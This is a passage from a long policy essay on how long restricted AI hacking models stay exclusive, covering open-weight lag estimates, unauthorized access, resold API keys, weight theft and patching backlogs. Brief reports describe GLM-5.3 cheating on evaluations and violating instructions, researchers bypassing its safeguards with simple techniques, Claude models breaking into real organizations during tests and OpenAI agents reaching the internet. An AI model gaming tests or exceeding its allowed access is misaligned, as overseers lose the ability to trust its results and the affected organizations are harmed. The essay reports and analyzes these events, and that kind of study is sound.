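A person can also doubt that open release is sustainable without wanting to ban it now. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this view, partly because closed models are about six months ahead. If the leading closed models are under control, that lead could give people warning of a coming danger, and the models could help them prepare. Such control is far from certain, since the same essay says nobody currently knows how to align AI.

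### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a private company should have. Much of it depends on facts that could change. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI in cyberattack and defense, argues that neither side's advantage is predetermined. It varies from tool to tool, and decisions about research and deployment can shift it. These are the main factual questions on which the camps differ:

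- **How soon will other developers match a restricted model?** If they need only weeks, restriction achieves little, and the choice is closer to one between openness and a ban on building.
- **How much does a new model add to what attackers can already do?** Saxe thinks skilled teams gain relatively little. Mowshowitz expects a flood of new exploits.
- **How much do excluded defenders lose?** Patches from large vendors may protect them well enough, or they may need to use strong models themselves.
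- **Do vetted defenders fix enough during a head start?** The case for tiered access is much weaker if they find flaws but don't repair them.
- **How often do vetted users leak or misuse access, and can developers limit the damage?** Frequent, irreversible leaks would favor lockdown.
- **Which capabilities have no adequate defense?** The answer may differ between software and biology.
- **Do temporary restrictions end?** If companies and governments keep them after the original danger has passed, the power argument becomes much stronger.
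- **Does restricting models draw money and attention away from resilience?** The two may compete, or a head start may give governments a reason to spend more.
- **Can governments enforce a ban on building dangerous systems, including abroad?** If they can't, a ban could leave the capability with whoever ignores it.

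## How soon other developers match a restricted model

Even if nobody steals a restricted model, it stops being exclusive when another developer builds one that can do the same things. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many companies to do so within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models run about eight months behind. Governments and research groups tested enough models during 2026 to check such estimates, at least for hacking.

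### Why exclusivity expires

Leading laboratories use many of the same published methods and hire researchers from one another. When one of them announces a new ability, its competitors learn that it is achievable and can more easily justify spending money on it.

Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper over time, as chip prices fall and training needs less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of this. More developers can afford to train such a model (the access effect), but the biggest spenders can also train better models for the same money (the performance effect).

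If training a model costs $100 million and efficiency improves fourfold each year, a competitor can match that model for $25 million after one year and for about $6 million after two. The original developer can also spend another $100 million to train a model that would have cost $400 million a year earlier. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, but everyone else still eventually gains each ability that it once had alone.

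Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It means the time between when an ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. She wants society to use that time to prepare rather than try to stop the spread, which would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell.

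The adaptation buffer can last longer than the replication lag. If a second company matches a restricted model but also limits who may use it, the replication lag ends, but most attackers still lack the capability.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the time other developers need to match a restricted model. It costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error. Other developers need enough answers of the right kind, but not the model's weights.

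### Aisle's test of small open models

If cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview did, it had few exclusive capabilities for other developers to match. Fort makes part of this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, based on Aisle's test of small, cheap models.

All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an outsider take complete control of a machine through its file-sharing service. Aisle showed the models only the function containing the flaw, explained that the function's data came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another model declared the code secure.

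Aisle had done much of the work of a real search by picking out the function. A searcher given a whole codebase, which may have hundreds of thousands of files, has to decide where to look, work out which data an attacker can control, and discard false alarms.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when given the repaired code. Aisle tested six models on the repaired function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged both the flawed and the repaired code correctly every time.

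False alarms matter much more in a full search. If a program has 10,000 functions and 10 have serious flaws, a model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 110 reports, 100 of them false. If it wrongly flags 10%, only about one report in a hundred is real. A freshly repaired function is an unusually hard case, so the error rate on ordinary code should be well below Aisle's two-thirds, but even a low rate creates a lot of work for reviewers.

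Fort accepts that his experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system can supply the missing steps, for example by running cheap models over everything and then filtering the results. Aisle's system has worked this way since mid-2025, using models from several developers. It has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

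That record is better evidence than the eight-model test because the search covered real software. But the results also depended heavily on expertise that most attackers and defenders lack. Aisle sells that expertise, so it benefits from the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

The small models did worse at planning the attack. Mythos Preview's full attack on FreeBSD was too large to send through the flaw in one request, so the model split it across 15. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but Aisle didn't test them.

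### What competitors had to match

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Mythos' ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

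The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Glasswing partners reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

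Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The model's skill at exploitation helps because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Aisle was therefore partly right about finding flaws, but its tests provide little evidence about the ability that competitors mainly had to match.

### The lag to another closed model

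GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement, and some people thought it was as good as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, many of them were comparing it with an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored close to the maximum.

A closed model from OpenAI matched Mythos roughly three months after the Glasswing announcement, give or take some weeks depending on which model counts as the match. On June 23, eleven weeks after the announcement, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the improved GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That summer, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had made a leap in exploitation similar to Mythos's.

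This didn't end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI also restricted access to these abilities. But Anthropic could no longer decide alone how long the restriction would last. If either company had dropped its limits, the other company's limits would have lost most of their value.

### The UK's measurement of the open-weight lag

A match by an open-weight model is more serious, because no company can withdraw the model or monitor its use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measures the lag between closed and open-weight models. The institute tests an open-weight model, finds a closed model that performed about equally well, and counts the months between their releases.

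It tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and V4-Pro, from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 call for more than ten years in the field.

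At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. On the main one, the 32-step corporate network it had used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

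The headline range of 4 to 7 months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. The institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model with enough hacking skill may also stall because it loses track of a long plan. Nobody defends these networks, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

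The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each would probably not get as far.

A lag of a few months can leave a large gap in capability. UK AISI estimates that before Mythos, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4 to 5 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the lagging models can.

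### American tests and claims of parity

When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the cost. Zhipu placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) disagreed.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That makes it about four months behind in hacking, the same as in the UK's narrow tasks, and six months behind overall. These are some of the scores, in percent:

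| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The two programming tests help explain the disagreement. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test but by 36 on the private one. The tests measure different skills, which may account for some of the difference. But developers can also tailor a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so public scores are less reliable evidence of parity.

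In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets toward full control using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

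The gap was smaller on the simulated network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

The institutes switched off the American models' external filters for these tests, so the scores show the most these models can do, not what an ordinary customer gets. An attacker without special access might find a weaker open-weight model more useful than a stronger closed one that refuses to help.

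### GLM-5.3 and the measurements since September

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This was a small tiered-access program that gave the partners a very short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then released the weights under a licence that permits nearly any use.

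Zhipu reported 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, higher than Fable 5's score. This is weak evidence of parity with Mythos. CyberGym gives a model the description of an old flaw and asks it to make the program crash, which is far short of a working attack. Epoch AI also suspects that leading models have nearly reached the highest score the test allows.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides more convincing evidence. It explains how Epoch made its file-stealing web page by having GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built a working attack. It compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. The fixes showed the model where to look, so the experiment is weak evidence of its ability to find unknown flaws.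 But the experiment does test exploitation, the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart in April.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but violated instructions in separate evaluations. Test scores can overstate a model's skill if nobody checks how it got its answers.

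Anthropic considers the head start over. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but Lambert, who favors open models, also thinks it crossed the Mythos threshold. If Anthropic and Lambert are right, a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview a little under five months after the Glasswing announcement.

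In Epoch's newest measurement, reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) published the result in *The Epoch Brief*, leads to about the time of the Glasswing announcement. But counting back from GLM-5.3's release leads to January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is clearly close to Mythos Preview at exploitation, but the evidence doesn't show that the two are equal.

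The main estimates of the open-weight lag differ because they cover different models and abilities:

| Source | Models tested | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
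| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates also differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The UK's hacking tests show it narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026. The eight-month figure in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4. That evaluation found the gap in general capabilities widening, as Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. Both findings can be true if Chinese developers have put extra effort into coding and hacking.

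### Anthropic's forecast so far

Anthropic made its forecast on June 2, 2026, so the 6-to-12-month period runs from December 2, 2026 to June 2, 2027. Part of the forecast had already come true by early December, when that period had barely begun. OpenAI had a comparable model by the summer, and by the end of August Zhipu had one that was at least close. Less than four months after making the forecast, Anthropic itself announced that similar models had arrived.

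It is less clear that "many" companies have such models. Google is plausibly the third. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index in October, but that index doesn't specifically measure hacking. Moonshot was still well short of this level in July. If anything, the forecast expected the first of these models too late, and it has until June to be right about "many" companies.

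In April, Alex Stamos gave Platformer an estimate of about six months, which has also held up well, since GLM-5.3 arrived in under five months. But he was talking about finding bugs, where Mythos Preview's lead was smaller and harder to measure.

By October, newer models had also overtaken Mythos Preview on Epoch's general index, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. An open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview ends the head start that began in April, but defenders with access to newer models may still have an advantage over attackers who rely on downloadable ones.

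### Why past lags may not carry over

Most measurements of the lag between developers compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public could use. Competitors could study those closed models, compare their own work with them and train on their answers. They could do none of this with Mythos Preview unless they got access through a partner. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* expected the restriction to slow Chinese developers for this reason, but not to stop them.

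Kimi K3 may be an example. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why the model did well on general tests but poorly at exploitation. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied its answers would get many examples of programming but very few of hacking. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove the accusation, because Moonshot may simply have spent less effort training the model to hack.

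Mythos is a less clean test of how soon other developers match a restricted model because Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release in June (Nolan, 2026). Competitors could then collect its answers on most subjects. A model that its developer never offered to the public in any form would give them less material to learn from.

How long a match takes also depends on the size of the restricted model's jump. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open-weight models kept trailing that trend by 4 to 7 months, matching it would have taken 11 to 14 months, until the spring of 2027. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in less than half that time.

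One likely reason is that Zhipu didn't need Mythos Preview's answers. According to Axios, it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Hacking suits this method because a computer can automatically check whether a program crashed or the attacker got the file. Other developers can build similar environments, so withholding a model's answers may offer less protection in hacking than in subjects where checking an answer takes an expert or a laboratory.

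The open-weight lag also depends on whether a developer chooses to publish its weights. Zhipu could have sold access to GLM-5.3 and kept the weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. If the few companies able to build such a model kept the next one closed, the lag could become much longer even if their technical ability stayed the same.

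## Leaks, resold access and stolen models

Attackers who can get access to a restricted model don't have to wait for another developer to match it. They can get access in three main ways, which differ in how much the original developer can undo afterward.

| What happens | What stops it | What the developer can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses the hosted model | Closing the outsider's route to the model | Answers the outsider has saved |
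| An admitted user resells or misuses access | Detecting the user and closing the account | Saved answers, including any the user has sold |
| Someone copies the weights | Nothing the developer can do | The model itself |

A developer can withdraw hosted access quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer under the US export-control order in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

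Switching a model off doesn't erase the answers it has already given. An exploit the model wrote keeps working until someone fixes the flaw. A competitor can also train its own model on saved answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

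Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. They reached it through an outside contractor's computer environment, and one of them reportedly worked for a contractor.

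According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model for two weeks.

The rest of the story came from one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it can't show what else they had done with it. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the source said the group had used the model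 regularly but not for cybersecurity. Complete logs of the group's requests would be a much better test of that claim.

It is also unclear when the access ended. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group could still use the model. Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI*, a brief secondhand summary, says the group lost access after two weeks. Both could be roughly right if someone closed the route soon after Bloomberg's story appeared. Just Security later reported the unauthorized access as a fact, but there is still little evidence of the group's purposes.

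David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every addition to the list made a leak more likely. His general point is reasonable, but this leak reportedly came through a contractor, not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. A developer that relied on such vendors could suffer the same kind of leak even if it admitted no outside defenders.

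Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get access, China must have done so already. This was a guess, but in June an unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the White House had restricted exports of Anthropic's models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. If true, it would show that the group had used the model, but not that it had stolen the weights.

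### Resold accounts and stolen keys

A person who can't pass a developer's checks can rent access from someone who has, or from a thief. On November 24, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. They said attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. An illegal reseller sells use of that connection without the developer's permission.

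The NCSC's description doesn't suggest that criminals had widespread access to restricted models. The attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness, and the officials thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the hacking software gave attackers nothing a typical criminal couldn't already get. It mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Criminals with a model like Mythos would probably have used more previously unknown flaws.

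Some resellers get their access by stealing API keys, the secret codes that charge requests to a customer's account. Google's research, summarized in *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), found that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. One service sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminals also using stolen keys to power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

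Access that a developer can revoke may still do harm before it is revoked. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on computing to have GLM-5.3 build a working attack on Firefox. A thief who spends $100,000 of a victim's money in a day could pay for about a hundred projects of that size before the victim looks at the bill.

Other resellers serve people in China, where American developers ban the use of their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and pass customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (The Information) cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who says six of its about 30 tenants are in this business.

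Resellers get around Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete them in person, according to Tom's Hardware. The face and the document are both genuine, but someone else will use the account.

Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 services that resell access to AI models and found that many secretly substituted other models. A model that one service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real Gemini 2.5 scored nearly 84%. The number of advertisements for a powerful model is therefore a poor guide to how many people have obtained it.

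All of this concerns ordinary accounts. Access to a restricted tier should be harder to resell, because Anthropic limits the number of users per organization in its upper tiers and OpenAI requires individuals to have a hardware security key. A seller with dozens of customers should also stand out, because their requests would be far more varied than a small security team's. A corrupt employee who adds a few requests to a normal day's work would be much harder to detect.

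Vetted users often get models with fewer safeguards. In 2026 tests, Claude models with reduced safeguards, including Mythos 5, broke into the systems of three real organizations, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

### The arithmetic of a growing list

If each of n organizations has an independent 1% chance of exposing the model in a given year, the chance of at least one exposure that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 39% for 50 organizations and 87% for 200. The formula is purely illustrative, but these are the figures that worry supporters of lockdown. About 200 organizations had Mythos by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

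A year may be too long a period to use, because Mythos Preview's head start lasted a little under five months if GLM-5.3 counts as a match. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one exposure within five months is about 19% for 50 organizations and 57% for 200.

In practice, risks also differ between organizations. Suppose that 190 of the 200 organizations are careful and each have a yearly risk of 0.1%, while the other ten are careless and each have a risk of 18%. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of at least one exposure barely changes, at 89%. Removing the ten careless organizations would cut that chance to 17%, while removing half the list at random would typically cut it only to about 66%. A developer that can recognize its riskiest members therefore gains more from securing or removing them than from keeping the program small.

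The risks are also not independent, because many organizations use the same cloud companies, login software and contractors. Sharing suppliers can make leaks rarer but much worse, since one failure could expose several organizations together. In the most extreme case, all 200 depend on a single supplier with a 1% chance each year of failing and exposing them all. The yearly chance of any exposure is then 1%, compared with 87% if the risks were independent, but an average of two organizations are exposed per year in both cases.

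The formula also leaves out the developer's own staff and contractors. If they had a 20% yearly chance of exposing the model, that risk would remain even if no defenders were admitted. Admitting 50 organizations with a 1% risk each would raise the total to about 52%.

One exposure does not necessarily end defenders' head start. A few people may be able to use a hosted model for a few days, while most attackers still have nothing comparable and defenders continue to fix flaws. The damage depends on who gets in, how long they stay and what they ask the model to do. With two weeks of access, a ransomware gang could do far more harm than a group of curious hobbyists.

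The timing of attacks in 2026 gives this view some support. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had been issuing patches at record rates by late September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Outsiders had reportedly reached Mythos Preview more than five months earlier. The NCSC later reported a rise in attacks, which it dates to September, just after Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3. The spread of open models and hacking software fits this timing better than the April leak does, though this doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, and attackers were also using older models.

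### Stealing the weights

The standard reference on preventing the theft of a model's weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from bribing employees to breaking into servers. They also proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

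1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. They thought that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

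A trusted-access program need not conflict with this advice, because its members usually don't hold the weights. But if the developer also offers the model through another company's cloud, the weights usually have to be on that company's machines, and thieves could steal them from there too.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at the time and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the third RAND level. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit slows a theft and gives the company more time to notice it. The spies in *AI 2027* need less than two hours to copy the weights. A hypothetical two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second.

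Outsiders can't easily judge how far the laboratories have moved up this scale by late 2026, because the year's known incidents mostly tested other parts of their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic left details about Mythos Preview in a publicly accessible database before the model's launch. The earliest of the three break-ins by Claude models happened in April, but Anthropic didn't disclose any of them until July 30. It found them in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Senator Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI was also slow to notice that its agents had got onto the internet.

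None of these failures involved stolen weights, which a company presumably guards more closely than draft announcements or test environments. But the slow detection is worrying, because limits on outgoing data help only if someone notices the theft in time. These incidents give little reason to assume a laboratory could stop a capable state that made stealing its model a priority.

If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, the head start would end against that state but could continue against everyone else.

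No developer can undo the theft of a model's weights, but the thief's advantage shrinks as other developers catch up. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after five months, a criminal who steals the restricted model's weights in the first week gets a head start of nearly five months, while one who steals them in the fourth month gets only one or two. The theft is more serious when no other developer is close to matching the model, or when the thief has the computing power and skill to keep improving it.

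## Whether defenders fix enough before attackers catch up

A head start protects people only if defenders fix the flaws and the fixes reach the affected computers before it ends. Finding serious flaws used to take rare skill and a lot of time. Mythos Preview made finding them much faster, and most of the delay now comes from checking reports, writing fixes and installing updates.

### From discovery to an installed repair

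One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used in billions of devices. Anthropic wrote that the model built an attack that could forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to visitors.

A finding like this is only a candidate at first, because models also report problems that don't exist. For open-source software, Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms. They reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report, which goes privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers, who may be volunteers, decide whether they agree, write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Users then have to install it, but with a library like wolfSSL, device makers first have to build the new version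 into their own products and send out an update.

Anthropic (2026) maintains a disclosure dashboard with running totals for its own scans of open-source software. Most of the May figures below come from an earlier version of that page, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
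|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings in May and 12% in November, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled.

The longest queue is of findings that no one has checked yet. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of them. Only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or bugs that maintainers already knew about, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many more. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without this review.

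Bug reports also pile up with maintainers. In the spring, several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner to try to get around the shortage of reviewers. Maintainers who sign up get free scans by the company's strongest models. They receive the findings immediately but have to check them on their own.

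Checking vulnerability reports can take maintainers a lot of work, as the data-transfer tool curl illustrates. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. The other nine still awaited a verdict, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). So about three-quarters of the reports with a verdict described no vulnerability. Other projects may get a smaller share of false reports, since experts have searched curl so thoroughly that few real flaws may remain.

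Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox this way. Users remain vulnerable until they install the update, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

In January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for publishing flaws. The company's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that models can now help write fixes and that researchers are rediscovering each other's bugs more often.

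Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, down from 30. Serious reports that have already passed the old 90-day limit get 30 more days before the company publishes them. It will agree on longer schedules for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. But shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers who were asking for a slower pace. If they miss a deadline, publishing the flaw warns users but also reveals it to attackers before a fix exists.

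### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic said that by late May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated critical or high severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

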